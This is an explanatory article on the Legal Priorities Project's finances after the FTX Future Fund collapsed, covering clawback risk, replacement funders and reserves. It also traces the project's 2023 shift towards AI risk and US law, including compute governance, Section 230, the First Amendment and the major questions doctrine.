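# The Legal Priorities Project after the collapse of FTX: funding and the turn to AI, November 2022 to 2023

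## What was the Legal Priorities Project before FTX collapsed?

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a small American nonprofit that studied how law could protect future generations, above all from catastrophes that might end human history. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar, led it from its beginnings at Harvard Law School. It is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Its largest recorded grants in 2022 came from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking body that was funded with cryptocurrency money and ended that November. Over the next year, LPP narrowed its research to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

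Whether FTX's collapse explains LPP's turn to AI depends partly on how much LPP had already worked on AI. AI was officially its top priority from the start, but its handful of researchers also worked on engineered pandemics, human rights law and opinion surveys.

### The ideas behind it

LPP grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where effort or money does the most good. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) traces how the movement's concern widened from poor people in distant countries to animals and then to people not yet born. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, is the closest outside witness to LPP's early years, though he was not entirely an outsider. He observed 59 of its online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, interviewed 53 people in and around the field, and by his own account turned from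 an observer into a participant in its strategy discussions.

The last of those widenings is called longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that the people who could live in the future may vastly outnumber those alive now, so anyone who gives their existence some weight, and expects their lives to be worth living, has reason to count human extinction as an enormous loss. One objection is that nobody can foresee what an action today will do in a thousand years. Longtermists reply that extinction is a partial exception because its effects are permanent.

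This explains the interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He assigned one in ten to AI, one in thirty to engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each to nuclear war and climate change. Ord concedes that these figures are highly speculative, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a longtermist, suggests a total below one per cent. But LPP's choice of subjects follows Ord's ranking of the risks more than his exact numbers.

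Legal longtermism is the study and use of law to protect people who will live in the far future. LPP researchers counted 81 national constitutions that mention future generations, and in 2021 the German Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law partly for their sake. The term would also cover a lawsuit to stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous product and a change in how regulators weigh unlikely disasters.

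### From a student group to a nonprofit

In its public launch announcement of August 2020, the Legal Priorities Project traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. According to LawAI's later *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the project at the law school in 2019, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett. By August 2020 the four had registered a charity, run a seminar at Harvard and a first summer research fellowship, and raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

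Winter was then dividing his time between Harvard and ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Martínez was at MIT and Schuett at Goethe University Frankfurt. O'Keefe already worked on AI, at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

They wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as an academic field, in which scholars would ask which problems most deserve a lawyer's attention before doing the legal research. They also considered founding a centre at a leading British or American law school. The announcement, made more than two years before FTX failed, listed the governance of advanced AI as the first of four areas of work, followed by risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions.

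### The 2021 research agenda

In January 2021 Winter and nine co-authors published *Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda*, the fullest statement of the aims of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). As LPP explained on its release, the first part defended setting priorities in legal research and laid out the philosophy and method. The second part covered the current focus areas, which were AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research" (how legal scholars should choose their questions, for instance between national and international law). It ended with space governance and animal law, as areas for further engagement. Climate change had dropped out of the main list since the launch, though Daniel Bertram wrote a chapter on extreme climate change in 2022. Protecting future generations was not a separate area because it was the purpose of the whole agenda.

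How did a topic earn its place? Condon, Winter and Schuett, in *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, an undated discussion paper, work through a closely related method in three stages:

- The topic has to be important, tractable and neglected. In effective altruism these words mean that a problem affects many people severely, that work on it can make headway, and that few others are doing that work.
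- Legal research on it has to be able to affect the far future, by lowering the risk of extinction, by changing humanity's long-run course or by speeding up progress.
- A longer list of secondary criteria then helps to select particular questions. It favours concrete solutions, practical consequences and questions that are not specific to one jurisdiction.

Two of the secondary criteria matter for what LPP did later. One favours questions that cross borders, so a programme built around American law would have scored poorly on it. The other favours more concrete questions when urgency is high, and Condon and colleagues name AI, along with pandemics and climate change, as a topic that is both urgent and uncertain. A researcher who came to believe that powerful AI was near could therefore move towards practical AI questions without giving up the method.

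The AI chapter, which opens the part on focus areas, is preserved in a briefing packet for a biosecurity webinar, the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023). Winter and his co-authors wrote that people who study priorities generally agree that shaping the development of AI is one of the world's most pressing problems, and they found "surprisingly little legal research" on its long-term implications. They proposed four lines of work: reducing existential risks from AI, preventing suffering on a vast scale, sharing AI's benefits, and setting priorities for further legal research on AI. They quoted Ord's ten per cent estimate but warned against relying on the precise number.

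The chapter divides existential risks from AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. For accidents, it separates the technical problem of making a system reliably do what it ought to do from the normative problem of whose values it should follow. Law can help with the technical problem only indirectly, by requiring developers to use whatever safety methods exist or by slowing development until they meet a standard. The chapter considers whether European rules would spread around the world or countries would compete by lowering their standards, and whether AI needs new regulators. It also considers whether liability could deter a developer from taking an existential risk, and whether a provision of the German criminal code already punishes creating one. On the normative problem, the co-authors wondered whether the techniques courts use to balance conflicting interests could help to combine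 conflicting ethical views.

These questions show that LPP took AI seriously before it lost its funder. But they are broad, and the examples in the accident section tend to be European. Much more work would be needed to turn a question like "does AI need new regulators?" into advice that an official in Washington could use.

Although AI had a place in the agenda, Bliss found that LPP focused on engineered pandemics in the early part of his study. The team judged AI highly important and neglected but less tractable, whereas litigation over unsafe laboratory practices, for example, looked feasible. LPP turned to AI as opportunities for legal and political action appeared. Bliss does not date this shift precisely, and elsewhere he says LPP was already giving policy advice with a focus on AI in its second year. His evidence for the team's reasoning comes from internal documents that outsiders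 cannot check, but the reasoning matches LPP's published method, in which a topic can gain priority simply because it has become easier to work on.

LPP revisited such choices at retreats on its theory of change, its account of how its work would lead to the results it wanted. Staff started from the end goal, a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe, and worked backwards. For policymakers to know and value research on existential risk, for example, LPP would first need relationships with them, and before that, relationships with groups already doing policy work. Staff admitted in an internal document that the end goal was far too vague to guide decisions, but they used it to keep the nearer steps aligned.

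### Staff, research and events in 2022

Most of what is public about the Legal Priorities Project's (LPP's) last year before the collapse comes from its own annual report, published in May 2023. The report ends with an appeal for donations, so its figures are more useful than its praise. In 2022, LPP spent about $1.1 million and had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff: 3.6 in research, 1.1 in events and other field-building, and 1.4 in operations and management.

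Four people joined this small group during the year. Matthijs Maas became senior research fellow in law and AI, Laurens Prins head of legal strategies, José Jaime Villalobos international law and policy fellow, and Mackenzie Arnold head of strategy and community building. LPP's search for senior researchers drew 79 applications, but Maas was the only person it hired from them. LPP attributed this to a shortage of senior lawyers who already knew longtermism or existential risk, which it called its main bottleneck.

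The board had five members: Winter, Martínez, O'Keefe, Schuett and Jade Leung, who joined in 2022. O'Keefe and Leung worked at OpenAI, and Schuett had moved from LPP's staff to GovAI, so a majority of the board worked at organisations devoted to AI. This doesn't show how they voted, but the board was already aware of AI before FTX collapsed.

The research covered a wider mix of subjects. Of the first ten academic papers listed in the annual report, only two were about AI. Schuett wrote one on how companies can organise their defences against AI risks, and Winter and two co-authors wrote the other on AI in the work of judges. Maas also wrote essays on AI governance and signed a contract with Oxford University Press for a book on it. Prins surveyed biosecurity experts about promising legal interventions, and Villalobos finished an internal report on long-term litigation. Other work contributed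 to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which gather existing international obligations into one text.

Apart from competition entries by outsiders, the largest group among the ten papers studied people's opinions. Martínez and Winter had earlier run an international survey of legal academics, *Protecting Future Generations*, and US law reviews accepted the paper in 2022. According to Bliss, the respondents generally believed that legal action today can influence existential risk and the long-term future. The survey provides little evidence about whether such laws would work, but LPP wanted to know about professional opinion because it hoped to persuade other lawyers that the subject belonged in the mainstream.

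Martínez and Winter also studied whether people in different cultures support legal protection for future generations, and what ordinary people understand by "existential risk". Judges tend to give a statutory term its ordinary meaning, so a legislator who wants to regulate existential risk should know beforehand how people understand the term.

LPP tried to influence government more directly with a writing competition, which it announced in June 2022. Entrants had to improve how cost-benefit analysis accounts for existential and catastrophic risks. Agencies use this procedure to compare a proposed rule's expected benefits with its costs. It handles such risks badly because their probabilities are small and hard to estimate, and because conventional discounting shrinks harms far in the future. The judges included two law professors and a retired economist from the White House office that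 reviews federal regulations. Six papers won prizes of $2,500 to $30,000. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won first place for a paper on how agencies should analyse catastrophic risk, an idea with roots in a summer fellowship at LPP the year before. The entries were anonymous, and LPP's staff did not judge them. LPP later conceded that poor timing and coordination might limit the competition's effect. With the competition, LPP was working on US regulation well before it made American law a priority.

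Its main event was the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, a week in Oxford in September 2022 for law and policy students and people early in their careers. LPP received 473 applications and admitted 35 people from 18 countries. The Institute was meant for newcomers, but only 40 per cent of those who attended had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, compared with 85 per cent of applicants. The selectors may have preferred people who already knew the ideas, or such people may have written better applications. Either way, the Institute reached fewer newcomers than it could have. Participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and some later reported changes of career plan, such as turning down a corporate law firm to look for policy work. There was no comparison with rejected applicants, so nobody can tell how many participants would have made similar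 changes anyway.

In June, LPP had also held a conference on longtermism and the law with the University of Hamburg, for about 30 participants. The conference was well received, but LPP later thought its scope was too broad and considered replacing it with events on narrower questions, such as the regulation of catastrophic risks from large language models. After September, LPP paused its other outreach because it lacked staff. The pause began before FTX collapsed, so the collapse did not cause it.

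### The FTX Future Fund and its end

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had pledged much of his fortune, once valued at $29 billion, to reducing existential risk. From February 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave money from his businesses to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including LPP.

On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's team announced its resignation. A US court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Besides the missing grants, organisations like LPP faced growing criticism of the whole existential risk movement, as Bliss recounts. A common charge in the press was that the movement drew attention away from present suffering and towards the fantasies of billionaire donors. Bliss thinks this charge rests on a shallow view of the people involved. But LPP had "longtermism"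 in the names of its conference and professional network, and it now had to present that word to law professors and officials who had just read about Bankman-Fried.

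## How much FTX money was at stake, and what replaced it?

Before it closed, the FTX Future Fund publicly listed two grants to LPP. The first, in April 2022, was $480,000 for research, two new hires and the summer institute in Oxford. The second, in June 2022, was $700,000 for a year of operations. The grants totaled $1.18 million, slightly more than LPP spent in 2022.

LPP may have received some or all of the $1.18 million before FTX collapsed, since a funder may pay a listed grant at once or in instalments. When the fund's team resigned, it said it was unlikely to honour its commitments to grantees, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The immediate damage to each grantee therefore depended on how much it had already received. LPP didn't publish that figure in its annual report for 2022. It offered major donors and close collaborators a private version with confidential updates,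 so the figure's absence from the public report doesn't show that LPP was unharmed.

### How much of the money arrived?

LPP's annual public tax returns, called Form 990, cover its income, spending and assets, and allow a rough estimate. *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns, lists $1,458,617 in contributions for 2022. The balance sheet for the end of that year, which Intellispect reproduces, shows no grants receivable (money that donors had promised but not yet paid), and there is no sign of a large write-off. The money LPP counted as income in 2022 had therefore almost certainly reached its bank account by the end of the year.

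The public versions of the returns omit the donors' names. If only the April grant arrived, other donors gave LPP about $979,000 in 2022, more than it had raised in total in any earlier year. If both grants arrived in full, other donors gave about $279,000. Either amount, or anything in between, is possible, but the first would have required a remarkably good year with other funders.

The April grant looks the safer of the two. In its list of the year's mistakes, the Legal Priorities Project complained that money for the summer institute became available only in late April, so it had to organise the event in a hurry. It also wrote that it had the funds to invite more people but was limited by the venue and its staff capacity. LPP didn't name the funder in either remark, but the date and purpose match the Future Fund's grant.

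LPP's return for 2024, which Siviq reproduces in detail, contains one more clue about how much FTX paid. A public charity has to show that it doesn't depend too heavily on a few private donors, so it adds up what each large private donor gave over five years and reports the part above 2 per cent of the charity's total support. For 2020 to 2024, LPP reported an excess of $986,231. If this came from a single donor, that donor gave about $1.2 million, which is close to the two FTX grants combined. However, several donors could produce the same figure, and Ben Delo, who funded LPP's first two rounds, may be one of them. The figure makes it plausible that FTX paid most of what it had promised, but it is far from proof.

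Funders' records are less helpful. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile built from grantmakers' tax returns, lists no FTX body among LPP's donors, but it traces only $10,996 of LPP's income for 2022, less than 1 per cent. It also would not show a payment from one of Bankman-Fried's businesses, because ordinary companies don't file Form 990.

### What happened to LPP's reserves?

The effect on LPP's finances is clearer in the following year. The figures below come from ProPublica, except the last row, which is net assets (what LPP owned minus what it owed) divided by average monthly spending that year.

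| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contributions | $750,428 | $1,458,617 | $870,664 | $7,701,541 |
| Total revenue | $750,428 | $1,458,617 | $963,314 | $7,852,814 |
| Spending | $439,049 | $1,144,643 | $1,116,668 | $2,055,293 |
| Net assets at year end | $413,824 | $727,798 | $225,945 | $6,023,466 |
| Months of spending covered | 11.3 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 35.2 |

LPP had grown quickly just before the collapse, spending 2.6 times as much in 2022 as in 2021, and an organisation that has just hired people can't easily shrink. In 2023 contributions fell by 40 per cent, but spending fell by only 2 per cent. Pay, benefits and payroll taxes rose from just under $500,000 to about $536,000. LPP also earned $92,650 in fees, its first recorded income other than gifts, but still ran a deficit of $153,354.

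After losing its funder, LPP kept operating at roughly the same size and drew down its reserves. Its cash fell from $743,811 at the end of 2022 to $168,221 at the end of 2023, less than two months of spending.

The fall in net assets from 7.6 to 2.4 months of spending somewhat overstates the change in LPP's freedom to act. Donors had restricted more than half of its net assets at the end of 2022, $385,139, to a particular purpose or period. Its unrestricted net assets were $342,659, or 3.6 months of spending, so LPP had a thin reserve even before 2023 began. They then fell to $195,557, or 2.1 months.

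LPP's net assets fell by $501,853 during 2023, but its spending exceeded its income by only $153,354. The remaining $348,499 of the decline is unexplained. Investment losses are an unlikely cause, because LPP held no investments at the end of 2022.

Without LPP's own explanation, there is no good basis for attributing the gap to FTX. Restricted funds fell by $354,751 over the year, nearly the same amount as the gap, which would fit LPP giving an unspent grant back to FTX. It would fit an accountant's correction just as well, for example if LPP had booked a grant in 2022 that belonged in another year. A nonprofit has to report such adjustments in Part XI of its return and explain some of them in Schedule O, but ProPublica's summary figures don't include either part.

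### Could FTX's creditors reclaim the grants?

LPP might have to return money it had already received. After a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its remaining assets, known as the estate, try to recover, or "claw back", payments the company made before the bankruptcy, so that its creditors can share them. FTX's creditors included customers who could no longer withdraw their deposits, and they stood to gain if the estate recovered what Bankman-Fried had given away.

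The main legal tool against a charity is a fraudulent transfer claim. Federal bankruptcy law lets the estate look back two years from the filing. FTX filed in November 2022 and the Future Fund had started only that February, so every grant it ever paid fell within the period. The estate can then win in either of two ways:

- It can prove that the company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors.
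- It can prove that the company was insolvent, or close to it in certain ways that the law defines, and received less than reasonably equivalent value in return.

Neither route requires the recipient to have done anything wrong. The second is a particular problem for charities because donors, almost by definition, get nothing of equivalent value for their gifts. Congress has protected some charitable gifts from this second kind of claim, but only gifts by individuals, and the Future Fund's money came from companies.

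A recipient can defend itself by showing good faith, but only to the extent that it gave the company something of value. LPP could have argued that the research it agreed to do was worth something. FTX's lawyers could have replied that papers on protecting future generations were of no use to FTX. A separate rule covers payments of existing debts in the 90 days before bankruptcy. Both of LPP's grants date from before that period, though a late instalment might have fallen within it.

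In 2023, for example, Effective Ventures settled with the estate and agreed to pay an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one American and one British, that housed several of the main organisations in effective altruism. It had passed some of the money on to others, who were in a better position. In the discussion under *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter on the court papers noted that the estate considered it uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients and accepted that they might have additional defences. The commenter thought this probably referred to a rule that protects later recipients who gave value in good faith and didn't know that the original payment was open to challenge. LPP appeared on the Future Fund's own list, so it probably couldn't have relied on that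 rule.

The FTX estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation, according to *FTX examiner report*, a forum post on the findings of the bankruptcy's independent examiner. The estate's lawyers thought the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of pursuing, but the post's author knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters. LPP's grants were more than twenty times that size, so it had good reason to take the risk seriously.

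If both grants had arrived and the estate had demanded all of the money, the claim would have exceeded LPP's net assets at the end of 2022 by about $450,000. LPP might have survived a partial settlement, but it couldn't have known what the estate would accept. An organisation in this position would find it hard to commit even money already in the bank to a new two-year salary.

The estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Grantees were then safe from being sued unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. The estate sued at least one other grantee, over payments made between March and October 2022.

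LPP's annual report for 2022 does not mention a demand or a repayment. LPP's total liabilities were below $65,000 at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, so it never recorded a large debt to the estate. This is only weak evidence that the estate made no claim, since accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record a disputed claim only once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. A lawsuit would appear in the records of the Delaware bankruptcy case, number 22-11068, but a quiet repayment might not, and the summary accounts cannot rule one out because of the unexplained $348,499.

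### Who replaced the Future Fund?

In May 2023 LPP asked for at least $1.1 million, which would meet its reserves policy and let it continue at its current size for another year. With more, it hoped to add one to three full-time staff. Until then it had relied mainly on large grantmakers in effective altruism, some of which had recently cut back. It wanted to diversify its donors so that it would not depend on a handful of grantmakers, or even one, but admitted that this was difficult for an organisation that deliberately chooses neglected topics.

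Five grants from this period have a named source. Three came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker then funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The other two came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make.

| Source | Date | Amount |
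|---|---|---:|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | second-half round, 2022 | $115,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, litigation research | February 2023 | $34,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | June 2023 | $170,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, summer fellowship | August 2023 | $75,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | second-half round, 2023 | $103,000 |
| **Total** | | **$497,000** |

The total is about 42 per cent of what the Future Fund had promised, and some of it was much less flexible. Good Ventures' page for the February grant, *Legal Priorities Project*, describes research into which lawsuits in South Asia might do the most good, on subjects including animal rights, pandemics and AI. Open Philanthropy gave the $75,000 specifically for a fellowship in law and AI. Only the $170,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates to June, was for general support, and it covered less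 than two months of LPP's spending, while the Future Fund's second grant had been meant to cover a year.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. It spent $753,162 helping individual grantees change careers, and listed its support for organisations separately. Its general support for LPP may have come from this effort, but Open Philanthropy described that support only as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

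LPP's contributions for 2023 were $870,664, or 79 per cent of the $1.1 million target. The comparison is rough because a grant won in 2023 could count as income in another year. For the same reason, the 2023 figure may not include all five grants in the table. Even if it does, at least $373,664 came from donors not listed there.

Some of these donors may appear in Grantable's profile under 2024, where it lists $245,000 from Vanguard Charitable and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. These gifts may have been made in 2023, since the profile also lists Open Philanthropy's August 2023 fellowship grant under 2024. But Vanguard Charitable manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities, and public records show who manages such an account, not who chose the recipient.

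The source of LPP's recovery is unclear for the same reason. Grantable lists $4,974,689 under 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust, another manager of donor-advised funds. That sum can't have been part of LPP's 2023 income, which was far smaller. Grantable also lists exactly $34,000 from the trust in 2023, so the trust probably passed on Open Philanthropy's litigation grant. This doesn't show who gave the nearly $5 million, which may have come from one donor or several.

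If LPP counted all of that money in 2024, the money made up about 65 per cent of the year's contributions. LPP had survived the loss of its largest known funder, but it may have become dependent on another. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks a "diverse group" of supporters without naming them.

Total revenue in 2024 was $7.85 million, more than five times the 2022 figure. At the end of 2024, the organisation had enough in reserve to cover almost three years of spending at that year's rate, and none of it carried donor restrictions. It then expanded quickly and spent $5.1 million in 2025, a rate at which the same reserve would have lasted only about 14 months.

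## Why did it turn to AI and US law?

On 2 May 2023, in its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project announced that AI would become more central to its research and that it would pay more attention to US law. It named five developments that had changed its thinking:

- Researchers expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, much sooner than before.
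- ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4 had led the public, legal scholars and officials to take AI more seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on which measures would reduce the risks from AI.
- Legal scholars and officials had become warier of longtermism since the FTX crisis.
- LPP had already made much of the case for protecting future generations through law, so it expected further work on this to achieve less.

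LPP's argument relied mainly on short timelines (estimates that transformative AI will arrive soon). They were its reason for turning to US law and for writing reports and primers, which reach decision-makers faster than journal articles do. They also counted against what LPP called "field-building inspired research", such as surveys of law professors and an encyclopedia entry on legal longtermism. That research could take many years to have an effect, and LPP had planned it when it expected transformative AI to arrive later. LPP would continue its fellowships and similar programmes.

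LPP planned no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations because it expected diminishing returns from them. It based three other changes on the developments as a whole: it would work more on existential risk than on other ways to improve the long-run future, more on AI than on other existential risks, and more on specific measures that AI companies and governments could soon adopt than on theory.

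### How good was the evidence?

LPP admitted in a footnote that two and a half years earlier, around the time it was writing its first research agenda, it had not anticipated its new focus on short timelines. Bliss cites a forecasting website where the average predicted date for the first general AI system moved from 2057 to 2031 in about a year.

The one analysis that LPP cited, a literature review from January 2023, was less dramatic. According to Bliss's summary, the surveys in it had median dates between 2039 and 2060, while estimates based on models centred on 2089. A single review can't show whether the dates are moving, but with a range of fifty years, the slower strategy that LPP was giving up could easily still have had time to work. LPP could reply that it didn't need to be confident of an early date, because it could still write the journal articles later if transformative AI arrives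 in 2060, whereas advice published in 2035 would be useless if it arrives in 2031.

The growth in public attention is easier to confirm. In an April 2023 poll that Bliss cites, 46 per cent of American adult citizens were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. In May, after LPP had published its report, the British government acknowledged an existential risk from AI for the first time.

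LPP thought this attention might lead officials to take seriously the danger of misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Lawyers could then help officials act on it. But if officials recognised AI's power and ignored misalignment, LPP thought lawyers would be needed to stop them from locking in bad policies. Both outcomes are plausible, but this reason would have supported more AI work however officials reacted.

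LPP gave two examples of the growing agreement on interventions: safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities, and compute governance, which uses control over computing hardware to oversee AI development. The agreement was probably narrow. According to a later LawAI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, few concrete proposals had won broad support. One was that law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category. Researchers can also agree on a measure before anyone knows whether it works. Still, a small legal team could do more with a short list of proposals than with the broad questions in its 2021 agenda.

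The claim of diminishing returns is the hardest to check. LPP had published surveys and papers on future generations and had contributed to a statement of human rights principles, but it didn't measure whether any of this had changed a law. It claimed only that more work would bring fewer new insights and less gain in reputation. The point about reputation overlaps with the damage from FTX, since work on longtermism would do less for LPP's reputation once longtermism's own reputation had suffered.

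### What FTX did to longtermism's reputation

Bliss describes 2022 as the year existential risk suddenly entered mainstream debate. In August, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* became a bestseller and won wide praise. Three months later FTX collapsed, and some critics went beyond the charge about billionaires' fantasies and dismissed existential risk as public relations for Bankman-Fried's businesses. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies many of the same dangers, also noted in its *2022 Annual Report* that the collapse had drawn media interest to institutions and communities in its field.

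This is good evidence of hostile press coverage, but it doesn't show what law professors and officials thought. LPP said they had become less receptive to work that focused explicitly on longtermism, but gave no examples. LPP was in regular contact with them, so its impression deserves some weight.

Longtermism had been hard to promote in politics anyway. One of Bliss's interviewees guessed that 99.5 per cent of policymakers don't realistically think humans could go extinct in the next hundred years. Another said that "long-term" in politics means a year from now. Some advocates had already stopped using effective altruism's vocabulary with officials, and LPP wrote that it had adjusted its arguments and tone to avoid polarising people.

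Concern about the risks themselves seems to have survived better. In December 2022, a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess existential risk. The Act was part of a huge defence bill and many members of Congress may never have thought about it, so its passage is limited evidence of their concern. But it suggests that an organisation could still talk to the US government about human extinction, provided it didn't begin with the moral importance of people in the distant future. Officials can want to stop AI from killing people alive today without having a view about that.

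LPP's new priorities suited this situation because it could discuss existential risk and AI without defending longtermism. General legal protection for future generations was much more closely tied to that philosophy.

### From short timelines to US law

LPP compressed its case for US law into two sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI may arrive soon.
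2. If it does, one of the companies already in the lead will probably build it, because others will have little time to catch up.
3. Most of the leading companies are American.
4. A country's law has its most direct effect on companies that develop AI there.
5. So research on US law has become more valuable relative to research on other countries' law.

LPP stated the first and last steps and the link between short timelines and an American developer. The argument also needs the second and fourth steps. Its conclusion is comparative, so US law could deserve more of LPP's time than before without deserving all of it.

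The argument reversed the earlier preference in LPP's published method for questions that weren't specific to one jurisdiction. LPP also hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on advanced AI, which suggests that its team didn't yet have all the expertise the new strategy required.

A critic could accept the argument about where AI will be built and still object to the focus on US law, because the most developed AI legislation in 2023 was European. In its *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems 2022 Legal Review* (January 2023), the law firm Gibson Dunn described the EU's AI Act as the first major AI regulation and reported that many expected it to set a precedent beyond Europe. European legislators were still negotiating the text, so a well-timed legal memo might have changed it. American companies that wanted European customers would have to comply with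 the Act. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

LPP had anticipated this objection and said it would keep studying other jurisdictions and international law, and would watch for ways foreign law could influence any stage of AI development. A stronger reply is that the AI Act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in Europe, and largely exempts research and development before that point. If a model could be dangerous during training or testing, American law applies more directly to an American developer. This supports LPP's change of emphasis, but it would not have justified ignoring Europe while lawmakers could still amend the Act. LPP didn't ignore Europe for long, and Winter later advised the European AI Office.

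### Four questions in American law

LPP saw its main contribution as working out which actions governments, companies and others could take against a given risk, which they should take, and which the law already allowed or required. It listed four topics for the United States without explaining them: compute governance, Section 230, the First Amendment and the major questions doctrine.

**Compute governance** is a policy idea rather than a legal doctrine. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are much easier to count and track than ideas or software, so a government could require companies to report very large training runs, or to get a licence before starting one. It could also restrict who may buy the chips, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of advanced chips to China.

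The legal difficulty is that export law lets the government control what leaves the country, but doesn't obviously let an agency decide what an American company may train in an American data centre. There is also a technical difficulty, because a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power will miss dangerous models once developers learn to build them with less.

**Section 230** is part of a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. If a user defames someone on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. It was unclear whether the same protection covers a chatbot's answers. If a court decides that an answer is information from someone else, such as the people who wrote the training data, Section 230 could block many lawsuits against AI companies, including claims under state law. If the company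 helped create the answer, the protection doesn't apply, and the threat of damages could push companies to be more careful.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Court decided that case without settling the question. Even a clear answer would achieve only part of what LPP wanted, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Liability would have to work indirectly, by making companies more careful about smaller harms.

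The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and both software and a model's output may count as speech. If a law singles out particular content, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws survive. Laws that apply regardless of content face an easier test. A ban on chatbots discussing certain dangerous subjects would therefore be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to protect a model from theft.

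The question was new when LPP wrote about it. A month earlier, the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes had called large language models "the first machines with First Amendment rights", though he told readers not to take this literally. Salib (2024) quotes him as an example of the growing view that AI output must be somebody's protected speech, which Salib rejects. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most of the regulations then under discussion would fail strict scrutiny, including bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. His argument threatens consumer protection more than the measures LPP cared about most, which were rules on how companies secure or test their most powerful models.

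Safety rules could still face legal challenges where they force AI companies to publish information, such as their safety tests. Courts used to be fairly lenient towards laws requiring businesses to disclose facts. But in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required certain pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. LawAI later warned that this decision and others since had made disclosure laws harder to defend.

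**The major questions doctrine** limits what agencies can do under old statutes. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* traces it to *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about a plan to change how power plants generate electricity. The Environmental Protection Agency based the plan on a broad instruction in the Clean Air Act to identify the best system for reducing emissions. The Court held that this instruction was not enough and that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for such an important decision.

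An agency that tried to regulate advanced AI under a statute that predates it could easily meet the same objection. LawAI has warned that even an agency's definition of "frontier AI" might be open to challenge. Congress can avoid the problem by passing a law that clearly gives an agency the power, but Congress is slow. Short timelines make American law more important but leave less time to change it, which creates a tension in LPP's argument. That makes the limits of existing law especially worth knowing, and LPP was better placed to study them than to get a bill through Congress.

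### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

LPP needed a way to compare the many laws it could study, so it proposed the "Most Important Case Hypothesis". This says that most of a law's effect on society may depend on how it performs in a few extremely important situations, rather than on how well it works on average. A "case" here is any such situation, whether or not it reaches a court.

An invented example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that its probability is 1 per cent. A government can pass only one of two laws:

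- Law A makes everyday AI products safer and saves 10,000 lives, but has no effect on the catastrophe.
- Law B does nothing about everyday harms, but reduces the probability of the catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

Law B's reduction is one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, 80 times as many as Law A. Yet in nearly every future, Law B achieves nothing and Law A would have been the better choice. Law B's advantage in expectation would be very much larger if future people were also counted, as LPP did for this purpose.

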